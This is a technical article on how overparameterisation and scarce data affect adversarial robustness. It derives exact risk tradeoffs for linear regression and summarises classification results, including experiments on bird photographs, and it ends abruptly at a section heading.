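# Overparameterisation and Adversarial Robustness: How Excess Parameters Move a Learner Away from the Best Tradeoff

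## Parameters, data and the two kinds of risk

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep predicting well when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object. The usual defence is to train the model on altered inputs. This often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a designer usually cannot minimise error on both kinds of input.

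Modern neural networks tend to have more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than training examples. Error on new, unaltered data often falls as the number of parameters grows past the number of training examples, even though textbook statistics holds that such models are prone to overfit, that is, to learn chance patterns in the sample. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, asked whether error on adversarially altered data falls as well, and remarked that the early answers conflicted.

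### Two risks

Suppose there are n training samples. Each consists of an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y. A model f with p trained parameters θ turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function ℓ scores a prediction against the label, for instance by the squared difference. The standard risk is the expected loss on a fresh input from the same source:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

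For the adversarial risk, an attacker who knows the model, the input and the label adds the most damaging perturbation δ of size at most ε:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The attack radius is ε. At ε = 0 the two risks are equal. For any larger radius, the adversarial risk is at least as large as the standard risk, because the attacker can always do nothing.

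A radius is hard to interpret without its norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares) limits the total change and is convenient for exact calculation. The maximum norm limits the change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may alter every pixel a little. For example, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. A change of ε in all d coordinates has Euclidean length ε√d, or about 55ε for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

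Definitions of risk also differ in ways that affect the numbers. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) compare the prediction on an attacked input with the true underlying function instead of the noisy label, so their risk leaves out the noise that no model could predict. In classification, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried, so a stronger attack could only lower that figure.

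Adversarial training applies the same worst-case idea to the training samples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

The inner maximisation finds the alteration of each sample that most raises the loss under the current parameters, and the outer minimisation changes the parameters to reduce that loss. The inner step has no formula for deep networks, so the training program approximates it by adjusting the input a few times in whichever direction raises the loss. The training radius need not equal the radius of the attack at test time, and choosing them separately often gives better results.

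### What the attacker exploits

A linear model shows the mechanism with almost no machinery. It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up, so its prediction is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. A perturbation δ shifts the prediction by ⟨w, δ⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps that shift at ε‖w‖, and the attacker reaches the cap by pointing δ along w. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses the same short argument: the attainable shifts fill the interval from −ε‖w‖ to ε‖w‖, whatever the input. With squared loss the attacker pushes the prediction further from the label, and the worst-case loss takes the closed form that Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, take as their starting point:

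$$\big(|y-\langle w,x\rangle|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2 .$$

Two linear models with weight vectors (1, 1) and (5, −3) make the same prediction on any input whose two coordinates are equal, since 1 + 1 and 5 − 3 are both 2. If all the data have equal coordinates and the label is their sum, both models have zero standard risk. But their norms are 1.41 and 5.83, so an attack of Euclidean size 0.1 can shift their predictions by 0.14 and 0.58, which makes their adversarial risks 0.02 and 0.34. The attack on (5, −3) works by making the coordinates unequal, which never happens in the data, so ordinary testing would not reveal the seventeenfold difference in adversarial risk.

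For a linear model, ‖w‖ is also the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. In a deep network, that ratio varies across inputs and the norms of the layers bound it only loosely, so the argument is only a guide there. A small norm is also not good in itself, because a model whose weights are all zero is immune to attack but useless for prediction.

### More parameters than samples

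A model is overparameterised when p exceeds n, and more heavily so the lower the ratio n/p, the number of samples per parameter. The two-weight model is overparameterised if it has a single training sample, say x = (1, 1) with label 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 then fit the sample, such as (1, 1) and (5, −3). Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including any noise. An overparameterised model can usually do this in infinitely many ways, and the training method determines which solution it reaches. In this example, gradient descent starting from zero weights raises both equally and ends at (1, 1), the interpolating solution with the smallest norm.

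Two common methods prevent interpolation. A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the training loss, which in this example gives two equal weights of 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.5, each weight is 0.8, and the model predicts 1.6 where the label is 2. Early stopping halts training before the fit is complete. Gradient descent passes through (0.8, 0.8) on its way to (1, 1), so here the two methods can produce the same model. In larger problems their results are similar but not identical.

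Adversarial training also penalises the norm. Expanding the squared loss above gives an ε²‖w‖² term, which is a ridge penalty with λ = ε², plus a cross term that multiplies the norm by the size of the prediction error. Because of the cross term, an adversarially trained model can still interpolate. On the single sample, adversarial training returns exactly (1, 1) for every training radius below √2, whereas any ridge penalty moves the weights away from it.

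Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, used the name double descent for the way standard risk changes as p grows. Test risk first falls, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every label. Beyond the threshold it falls again, often below its earlier minimum. One of their demonstrations used a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits, both the test risk and the norm of the weights peaked at 10,000 features.

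The small example reproduces the peak in the norm. Suppose a second sample, x = (1, 0.9), should have the label 1.9, but noise has raised it to 2.3. With two samples and two weights, the only interpolating solution is (5, −3). The two inputs point in nearly the same direction, so only large weights of opposite sign can produce the noisy difference between their labels. If the model gains a third feature, equal to 0 in the first sample and 1 in the second, there are many solutions again, and the smallest is roughly (1.02, 0.98, 0.40), with norm 1.47. The third weight absorbs most of the noise. This feature is contrived, but in a large random model some combination of features will generally have the same effect. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) explains the peak in general through the smallest singular value of the data matrix,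 which is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. When that value is close to zero, a little noise in the labels produces large weights.

In this example, the extra sample did the damage by raising the norm from 1.41 to 5.83. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of the effect, in which p stays fixed and n approaches it. A peak on a plot against model size therefore depends partly on the amount of data.

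Double descent also does not always appear. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) credits Hastie and colleagues with showing that it disappears under the best ridge penalty. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models, perhaps because practitioners routinely regularise. They add that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a nonlinear model's complexity. For a problem with many classes, Belkin and colleagues expect the interpolation threshold to be near n times the number of classes. ImageNet has about a million images and a thousand classes, so a network may need a billion parameters to reach the threshold, and can have p far above n without interpolating.

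The falling norm beyond the threshold is a reason to expect adversarial risk to follow the same curve. But an interpolating model reproduces its noisy labels, and an attacker can nudge a test input onto a nearby training point whose label is wrong. Hassani and Javanmard also note that robustness depends on the worst prediction in a ball around each input, so a perfect fit at the centre may be worth giving up. The number of parameters, the shortage of data and interpolation are thus separate possible causes of poor robustness, though they often occur together. They are especially hard to separate in linear models, because each new parameter adds an input coordinate that the attacker can alter. In random-feature models, the number of parameters p can change while the input dimension d stays fixed.

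### The frontier and the three gaps

Each model can be plotted as a point, with its standard risk on the horizontal axis and its adversarial risk, at a fixed attack radius, on the vertical axis. Adversarial risk is never smaller than standard risk, so no point lies below the diagonal. The lower-left edge of the attainable region is the optimal frontier, where neither risk can be reduced without raising the other, even with unlimited data and computation. The frontier runs from the predictor with the lowest standard risk, at the upper left, to the one with the lowest adversarial risk, at the lower right. If one model minimises both risks, the frontier is a single point. Javanmard and colleagues trace the frontier by minimising a weighted sum of the two risks and varying the weight, which leads to an explicit solution for linear regression.

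The frontier depends on the attack radius and the data distribution, and can also depend on the permitted models. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) treats a two-class problem with Gaussian data, where the frontier applies to every possible classifier. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, instead compute frontiers within specific classes of model, including two-layer networks of a given width (number of units). Widening such a network can change both its risks and the frontier they are compared with.

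A real learner has only n samples. If we train it with a training radius of zero, then again with larger and larger radii, and evaluate every resulting model against the same attack, the results trace the learned tradeoff curve. This curve lies above and to the right of the frontier, and the distance between the two is the frontier gap. There is no agreed way to reduce the gap to one number, but a natural measure is the learner's extra adversarial risk at equal standard risk.

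"Gap" also refers to other quantities, which can change independently. Hassani and Javanmard use it for a model's adversarial risk minus its standard risk, which is the height of the model's point above the diagonal in the plane. This gap can be large even on the frontier, where no better tradeoff is possible, and it is zero for a model that ignores its input.

Xiao and colleagues define the robust generalization gap as adversarial risk on the test distribution minus adversarial risk on the training samples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) already used "generalization gap" in this sense, and it is the usual measure of robust overfitting, in which test adversarial risk rises while adversarial training loss is still falling. The gap cannot be plotted in the plane, which contains no training losses. A model that fails on every attacked input in both training and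 testing has a robust generalization gap of zero, and Xiao and colleagues warn against interpreting that as success.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study a "cross generalization gap", the standard risk of a robustly trained model minus that of an ordinary one. This gap is the distance along the standard-risk axis between two learned points, neither of which has to be near the frontier. Only the frontier gap separates the loss due to the learner's own shortcomings from the loss that the problem imposes on any learner.

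### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Exact calculations come closest to measuring the frontier gap. They typically take the proportional limit, in which n, p and d grow together at fixed ratios and the random risks converge to deterministic values. Plotting the learned curve and the frontier together then shows how the distance between them changes with n/p. But these calculations rely on artificial assumptions, usually Gaussian inputs and a linear or random-feature model.

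General theorems give up that precision to cover more cases. Peng and Yang argue that even if one interpolating estimator does badly, another might do well. They therefore study the minimax rate over all interpolating methods, which is the fastest rate at which any such method can reduce its worst-case risk as n grows. But a rate leaves constants unspecified, and we can learn little from it about a particular dataset. Some bounds are too loose to predict anything, as Xiao and colleagues concede about bounds based on weight norms, including their own.

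The most direct way to test whether extra parameters change a trained network's robustness is to vary its width while holding the data, the attack and the training recipe fixed. This can show whether adversarial error rises or falls, but not how far it is from the best possible, because nobody knows the optimal frontier for photographs. The result also depends on the recipe, since a penalty or stopping time that suits a narrow network may handicap a wide one. Comparisons across published models cover much larger sizes and many more training methods. However, the bigger models often also had more data, longer training or newer techniques, so a correlation between size and robustness does not establish which factor caused the improvement.

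## Exact results for linear regression

In linear regression, both the optimal frontier and the learned tradeoff curve have exact formulas, so we can calculate the distance between them. Javanmard and colleagues calculated this distance for a simple version of the problem. Each input consists of p independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The label is the inner product ⟨x, θ₀⟩ plus Gaussian noise, where θ₀ is the vector of true weights the learner must estimate. The learner fits a linear model with one weight per coordinate under squared loss, and the attacker may move any input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

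The calculation takes the proportional limit. The signal and the noise grow with n and p, so that the squared length of θ₀ divided by p tends to a constant V², and the noise variance divided by p tends to a constant σ². Risks are also divided by p, so a risk of 1 means a squared error of p. In the limit, the results depend only on n/p, V, σ, and the attack radii in training and testing.

A linear model responds only to changes along the direction of its weight vector. Inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, so an attack with a fixed radius of 0.5 along it moves the prediction by half of the prediction's standard deviation. The same attack changes the input as a whole by under 2% when p = 1,000, because a typical input has length √p, or about 32.

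### Both risks in closed form

Suppose the learner ends up with weights θ. On a fresh input its error is the label noise plus ⟨x, θ₀ − θ⟩. Both parts are Gaussian and independent, so their variances add:

$$R(\theta)=\sigma^2+\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{p}.$$

The attacker adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of the error, whatever the input. Squaring the sum produces the original squared error, the square of the attacker's contribution, and a cross term that contains the average absolute error. For a Gaussian error, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. If we write ν for ‖θ‖/√p, the adversarial risk is

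$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=R(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,\nu\sqrt{R(\theta)}+\varepsilon^2\nu^2 .$$

The cross term matters most when ε is small, since it shrinks in proportion to ε while the last term shrinks with ε². It also makes prediction errors and large weights compound each other. The same weight norm adds more adversarial risk when the standard risk is large, because the attacker is adding to errors that are already large.

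### Why the frontier consists of shrunken copies

The standard and adversarial risks depend on θ only through its distance from θ₀ and its norm. For a fixed norm, both risks are smallest when θ is as close as possible to θ₀, which happens only when θ points in the same direction as θ₀. So every model on the frontier has the form cθ₀ for some c between 0 and 1.

To find the value of c, Javanmard and colleagues minimise the adversarial risk plus a weight ω times the standard risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = 1/(1 + γ), where γ solves the pair of equations

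$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon A}{1+\omega+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon/A},\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt{(1+\gamma)^2\sigma^2+\gamma^2V^2}}{V}.$$

The quantity A is the model's root-mean-square error divided by its norm, √R/ν. As ω grows very large, γ goes to zero and the solution approaches the true weights. At ω = 0, only the adversarial risk counts, and the solution is the lower-right end of the frontier. These equations do not depend on the number of samples, so the frontier does not move as n/p changes, and any change in the frontier gap comes from the learner.

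### From adversarial training to five numbers

The learned curve is much harder to calculate, because the trained weights depend on every entry of the training data. The closed-form loss from the previous section removes the attacker from the problem. If rᵢ is the error on training sample i, adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|+n\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

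The middle term, which ridge regression lacks, penalises the absolute size of the training errors. Like most penalties on absolute values, it tends to make some of these errors exactly zero.

The remaining problem is a minimisation over p weights, and its objective contains n × p random numbers. Javanmard and colleagues first treat the training errors as free variables and introduce a vector u, over which they maximise, so that any mismatch between those errors and the data makes the objective infinite. Training becomes a minimax problem. This adds a maximisation just after they eliminated one, but the data matrix X now enters the problem through a single term, uᵀXz, where z is the estimation error (θ − θ₀)/√p.

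That form is what the convex Gaussian min-max theorem requires. The theorem extends an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988, and it permits the replacement

$$u^\top Xz\quad\longrightarrow\quad\|z\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top z,$$

where g and h are independent vectors of standard Gaussian numbers, of lengths n and p. The two expressions differ for any particular dataset. The theorem guarantees that the two games have the same value in the limit, and that the winning z has the same length in both. It needs X to be Gaussian, the objective to be convex for the minimising side and concave for the maximising side, and both sides to choose from bounded sets.

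The problem now involves n + p random numbers instead of n × p, and it depends on u and z only through their lengths and their alignment with g and h. The best directions can therefore be worked out by hand. Sums over many coordinates converge to their averages, which removes the randomness. Five scalars remain: the length of the estimation error, the length of u, the length of a second auxiliary vector associated with the norm of θ, and two variables that turn square roots into simpler quadratic expressions. The resulting problem has a unique solution for the estimation error, which a computer can find quickly. The solution also gives the norm of θ, and putting both values into the two risk formulas gives the risks.

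The theorem covers every ratio n/p when the training radius is positive. When the radius is zero, it covers only n/p > 1, because least squares has infinitely many solutions when n/p is below 1.

### How the learned curve moves

Javanmard and colleagues plotted the frontier and several learned curves for V = σ = 1 and a test radius of 0.5. They also trained models with p = 1,000 by gradient descent and calculated their risks from the closed forms. The simulated points lie close to the predicted curves, so the limit is a good approximation at that size. The learned curves approach the frontier as n/p rises.

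They also prove that for every point on the frontier, there is a training radius at which both risks of the trained model tend to that point as n/p grows without limit. This happens because, with many samples per parameter, the training loss becomes the adversarial risk at the training radius, and its minimiser is a shrunken copy of θ₀. Raising the training radius from zero to the test radius then traces the whole frontier. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not establish how many samples per parameter are enough.

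When n/p is below 1, adversarial training with a small or moderate radius lowers the standard risk, and does so more steeply the closer n/p is to 1. The benefit weakens as data become plentiful. At n/p = 10, the standard risk hardly changes as the training radius first increases, then starts to rise at a radius of about 0.15. Adversarial training acts as a penalty that shrinks the weights. This removes some of the noise that the model has absorbed from the sample but adds a systematic bias, and with plenty of data there is little noise to remove.

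For n/p above 1, an expansion around a radius of zero makes this precise. With V = σ = 1, and writing κ for n/p, the standard risk at a small training radius ε is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}-2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\kappa}{(\kappa-1)^2}\,\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The slope is about −3.2 at κ = 2 and −0.2 at κ = 10. It is never positive, so a small enough dose of adversarial training helps standard risk at any finite n/p. The harm people associate with adversarial training comes from larger doses.

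Double descent also occurs under adversarial training. In Javanmard and colleagues' plots of standard risk against p/n, the peak stays near p = n when the training radius is small and moves to higher p/n as the radius grows. A model with twice as many parameters as samples can therefore be well past the peak under ordinary training but closer to it under adversarial training. In the same plots, the lowest standard risk for this kind of linear target occurs where there are more samples than parameters, not in the second descent.

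### A worked example

This subsection uses the formulas to calculate the frontier gap for V = σ = 1 and a test radius of 0.5, as in the plot described above. The calculations also use standard results on least squares and Gaussian estimation. Javanmard and colleagues do not report the resulting numbers.

The true weights have a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 1 + 0.80 + 0.25, or 2.05. The adversarial risk is lowest at c ≈ 0.52, where it is 1.76 and the standard risk is 1.23. The frontier runs between these two points. A model that always predicts zero has a standard and adversarial risk of 2.00, because the attack cannot change its predictions, so it does slightly better than the true weights under this attack.

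When n exceeds p, unpenalised least squares has a standard risk and a ν² that both equal κ/(κ − 1), where κ = n/p. Its adversarial risk is therefore 2.05 times that factor, which is 4.10 at κ = 2 and 2.28 at κ = 10. When n is smaller than p, the natural choice is the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. At κ = 0.5, this solution has a standard risk of 2.5, a ν² of 1.5 and an adversarial risk of 4.42.

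No method can reach the frontier from a finite sample, so to tell how much of the gap comes from limited data and how much from a poor method, we need the best estimator that the same data allow. Suppose the true weights come from a Gaussian prior under which no direction is more likely than another. The estimate of θ₀ with the lowest expected squared error is then the posterior mean, which in this setting is a ridge estimate. Its remaining error per coordinate, q, solves q² + (n/p)q = 1, which gives 0.78, 0.41 and 0.10 at the three ratios.

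Any other estimate has an error of q plus its squared distance from the posterior mean, per coordinate. The argument for the frontier therefore still applies with the posterior mean in place of θ₀, so the best estimate for a given norm is a rescaled posterior mean. The optimal scale is 0.47 at n/p = 10 and 0.29 at n/p = 2. When n/p is below about 0.79, including at n/p = 0.5, the best defence is to set the scale to zero and ignore the data, because they are too weak to justify any weights that an attacker could exploit.

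The table gives the adversarial risks, along with those of adversarial training at a radius of 0.5, which come from solving the scalar equations numerically.

| n/p | Least squares | Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | Best possible from the data | Lowest point of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.42 | 4.2 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 2.31 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.76 |

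Missing data account for part of the gap between least squares and the frontier's lowest point, namely the distance from the frontier to the best possible estimator, which is 0.24, 0.20 and 0.06 at the three ratios. The method accounts for the remaining 2.42, 2.14 and 0.46, or about nine-tenths of the gap at every ratio on this measure.

That share depends on where on the frontier we measure. At n/p = 10, least squares has a standard risk of 1.11. At that standard risk, the adversarial risk is 1.78 on the frontier and 1.99 for the best estimator from the data. The shortage of data therefore explains 0.21 of the gap, and the method explains 0.28. For someone who needs accuracy as well as robustness, the shortage of data matters more than the table suggests. This comparison is impossible at the two smaller ratios, because least squares has a higher standard risk than any point on the frontier.

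How much adversarial training improves on least squares depends on n/p. At n/p = 0.5 it barely helps, because with its penalty on absolute errors the solution still fits roughly seven in eight training labels exactly, including their noise. At n/p = 2 it roughly halves the adversarial risk of least squares but still has a higher risk than a model that always predicts zero. At n/p = 10 it comes within 0.02 of the best possible adversarial risk.

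A larger training radius removes most of the excess adversarial risk. With n/p = 2 and a training radius of 1.0, twice the attack radius, the adversarial risk falls to about 1.97. With n/p = 0.5, any training radius above about 1.98 sets all the weights to zero, which is the best possible solution at that ratio. Training at the attack radius is optimal only with unlimited data. When data are scarce, the penalty must also suppress sampling noise, which the attack radius does not take into account.

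### Excess parameters or missing data

Every column of learned models in the table gets worse as n/p falls from 10 to 0.5. There are two problems with treating this as evidence that excess parameters move a learner away from the frontier.

The adversarial risk of least squares peaks at n = p, where it is infinite, and falls as more parameters are added. It is 4.42 at n/p = 0.5 and about 2.6 at n/p = 0.1. As n/p tends to zero, the smallest-norm solution shrinks towards zero, so its risk approaches 2.00, the risk of predicting zero. Adding parameters beyond n = p therefore brings unpenalised least squares closer to the frontier, though mostly because it learns less. The risk of the best possible estimator has no such peak, rising steadily to 2.00 as n/p falls to 0.79 and staying there at lower ratios.

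The second, more serious problem is that p in this model is the number of parameters, the dimension of the input and the scale of the signal, all at once. Suppose a learner has 2,000 samples and 1,000 parameters. Doubling the parameters gives the attacker 1,000 new coordinates to alter and the learner 1,000 more true weights to estimate from the same sample. It also doubles the squared length of θ₀ and the noise variance, since both grow in proportion to p. If we instead leave p alone and discard half the samples, none of these changes occur. But n/p falls from 2 to 1 in both cases, so the formulas give the same risks per coordinate.

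Results in this model therefore cannot distinguish an excess of parameters from a shortage of data. A shortage of data is the more natural description, because each added parameter corresponds to a real effect that the learner needs to estimate, whereas widening a neural network trained on the same photographs adds surplus units. Extra parameters in the linear model also cannot help it represent the target better, which is the main reason for adding parameters in practice. In random-feature models, the number of parameters can vary separately from the input dimension.

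The worked example supports the narrower conclusion that, when there are few samples per parameter, a penalty of the right strength avoids most of an unpenalised learner's excess adversarial risk without changing the number of parameters.

### Other attacks and unequal inputs

The Euclidean attack and the independent, identical input coordinates are convenient assumptions, and real data satisfy neither. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) extended the frontier calculation to any attack norm and any input covariance. They note that the Gaussian min-max method does not give analytic results outside the Euclidean, equal-variance case, so they use a simpler argument based on Lagrangian duality. Their results hold only up to constant factors.

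The formula for adversarial risk barely changes. In place of the Euclidean norm of the weights it has the dual norm, defined as the largest shift in prediction that an attack of size 1 can cause. For an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A near-optimal robust model then minimises

$$(w-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma\,(w-\theta_0)+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

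where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. Against Euclidean attacks the solution is the ridge formula (Σ + ε²I)⁻¹Σθ₀, where I is the identity matrix.

When the input coordinates have different variances, robustness shrinks θ₀ unevenly rather than by a single factor. The weights stay almost unchanged in directions where the inputs vary a lot and shrink where they vary little, because an attack of a given size is large there compared with the natural variation. If the attacker can alter every coordinate, the penalty on the weights' absolute values tends to set small weights to zero.

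Dohmatob and Scetbon also identify a "free lunch" threshold for excess standard risk. A model allowed more excess risk than this threshold can match the best adversarial risk of any linear model, up to a constant factor, so it need not sacrifice more accuracy. In the worked example, their formula gives c = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The resulting model's excess standard risk is only 4% of that from predicting zero, and its adversarial risk is 1.85, compared with an optimum of 1.76.

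Because of its constant factor, however, this result is too loose to capture a tradeoff as small as the one in the example. The inequality behind it allows a factor of up to about 1.8, whereas the adversarial risks at the two ends of the example's frontier, 2.05 and 1.76, differ by a factor of less than 1.2.

The theorem is more informative where the tradeoff is large. Dohmatob and Scetbon work through one case where the inputs have length about 1 and the true weights equal 1 in s of the d coordinates and 0 elsewhere. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and no label noise, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true weights have a Euclidean norm of 10. An attack of size 0.1, a tenth of the input's length, shifts the true model's prediction by 1, which is ten times the labels' standard deviation. The true model therefore has an adversarial risk of 1, while predicting zero has a risk of 0.01.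 A model with half the root-mean-square error of predicting zero must still have at least half the true weights' norm, so its adversarial risk is at least 0.25. Accuracy and robustness are nearly incompatible in this case, and more data would not help.

These results concern the best model in the population. They show how the frontier changes with the attack and the inputs, but not how far from it a learner trained on n samples ends up.

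### Training by stochastic gradient descent

The learned curve above assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the adversarial loss. Sabelli (2026) instead analyses the training process for stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh sample at every step. After t × p steps the learner has seen n = t × p samples, so the training time t equals n/p. As the dimension grows, the random path of the risks converges to a deterministic curve, which a system of differential equations describes for inputs of any covariance.

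For squared loss, the average motion of the weights is that of ridge regression with a penalty and a learning rate that change during training. With A again standing for the root-mean-square error divided by the norm of the weights, now in Sabelli's scaling, the effective penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon A}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon/A}.$$

This is the same expression as the shrinkage γ on the frontier with ω = 0. Early in training, the weights are small and the errors are large, so A and the penalty are both large. As the fit improves, the penalty falls and the effective learning rate rises above its nominal value. At the most robust point of the worked example, A is about 2.15, which gives a penalty of 0.93, nearly four times ε². Because ε² is so much smaller, using it as the penalty shrinks the weights only to 0.8 of their true size, whereas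 the optimum is 0.52.

If the ratio A converges, the weights approach the ridge solution for the final value of the penalty. Sabelli supports the condition with simulations but does not prove it in general. For very small learning rates and noiseless labels, the limit falls into one of three regimes. With inputs of equal variance, the true weights minimise the adversarial risk for every radius up to √(2/π), or about 0.80. Between that radius and √(π/2), or about 1.25, the optimum is a shrunken copy of the true weights, and beyond that it is zero.

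So without label noise there would be no tradeoff at a radius of 0.5, and the frontier of the worked example would be a single point. With any noise, the cross term in the adversarial risk is no longer zero at the true weights, so some shrinkage lowers that risk at every positive radius. In the worked example, the radius at which zero weights become optimal falls from 1.25 without noise to 0.89 with it.

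A learning rate that stays too large can also keep a learner from the frontier, even with unlimited data. In ordinary least squares without noise, every sample's gradient is zero at the true weights, so a constant learning rate below a known limit brings the weights steadily closer to them. Under attack, individual samples still have errors at the optimum, and their gradients keep moving the weights. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate then guarantees steady progress towards the optimum. Where training does settle, a constant rate leaves the risk above that of the limiting ridge solution, and the excess disappears only as the rate goes to zero.

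## Linear classification with more or less data

Changing the number of samples while keeping the model fixed also changes the ratio n/p. In the regression results above, more samples per parameter bring the learned curve to the frontier. Some results on linear classification seem to conflict with this. With few samples, adversarial training can raise the error under attack, and extra samples can make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs.

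### How adversarial training can raise robust error

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study a problem in which perfect robustness is possible. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate equals ay for some fixed a, and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label. A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so p = d, and the theorem assumes n < d − 1. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by up to ε, where ε < a. Clarysse and colleagues call such an attack "directed" because it targets the part of the input that carries the class.

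A classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes on clean or attacked inputs, so the optimal frontier is a single point at zero error. A trained model's vertical distance from the frontier is therefore its robust error (the share of attacked inputs it misclassifies).

Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin, meaning the unit vector w that maximises the smallest value of y⟨w, x⟩ over the training set. Adversarial training does the same after moving every training point towards the boundary by the training radius. With more dimensions than samples, the noise coordinates can separate the training labels by themselves, with some margin m. If the classifier puts weight w₁ on the signal and the rest of its length on the noise, its smallest margin is

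$$(a-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})\,w_1+m\sqrt{1-w_1^2}.$$

The maximum occurs when the weights on signal and noise are in the ratio a − ε_train to m. The training attack makes the signal look weaker and leaves the noise alone, so weight moves from the signal to the noise. The robust error is then

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(a-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(a-\varepsilon)}{\sigma m}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Any increase in the training radius raises this error.

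Having little data matters because it makes m large. A few random points in many dimensions are far apart and nearly perpendicular, so some direction will by chance separate them by a wide margin. When d is at least five times n, m is close to σ√(d/n − 1). The table uses this approximation with a = 6, σ = 1 and a test radius of 4, the settings in Clarysse and colleagues' simulations.

| Samples per parameter | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training at radius 4 |
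|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 34% |
| 0.001 | 35% | 45% |

As data become scarcer, the harm from adversarial training first grows, then shrinks because ordinary training fails too. Clarysse and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in simulations with d = 10,000. Once n exceeds about 2d, the noise coordinates cannot separate the labels, and both methods find the true direction exactly. So adversarial training never beats ordinary training in this model. In the regression example, however, the best training radius was larger than the attack radius when data were scarce.

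The direction of the attack accounts for much of the difference. A Euclidean attacker, who can move points in any direction, would reduce the margin of every training point by ε_train‖w‖. This reduction is the same for all unit vectors w, so adversarial training would return the same classifier as ordinary training, provided the classes remain separable under attack. However, Clarysse and colleagues extend their theorem to one undirected attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. This attacker does best by putting the whole change on the coordinate with the largest weight, which under their conditions is the signal coordinate.

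### Bird photographs

To see whether networks behave the same way, Clarysse and colleagues used a version of the Waterbirds dataset, in which photographs of water birds and land birds are pasted onto random backgrounds. Their main model was a ResNet50, a standard image network, already trained on ImageNet. One attack brightened or darkened only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and another applied motion blur only to the bird.

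With the lighting attack, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training below about 200 images and a lower one above that. With motion blur, it raised the robust error at 20 images and lowered it at 50. Clarysse and colleagues show most of these errors only in plots, but they give numbers for a check on early stopping. At 20 images under the lighting attack, with both methods stopped at their best point on held-out data, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Early stopping reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, so fitting the training data completely explains only part of the difference.

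In the conference version, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) also tested the same photographs with Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks, which alter every pixel slightly and are the usual attacks in robustness research. Against these attacks, adversarial training lowered robust error even with few images, although it raised standard error. Their warning therefore applies to attacks that remove evidence about the class, such as shadows, blur or a sticker over part of an object.

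### Gaussian classes and a linear loss

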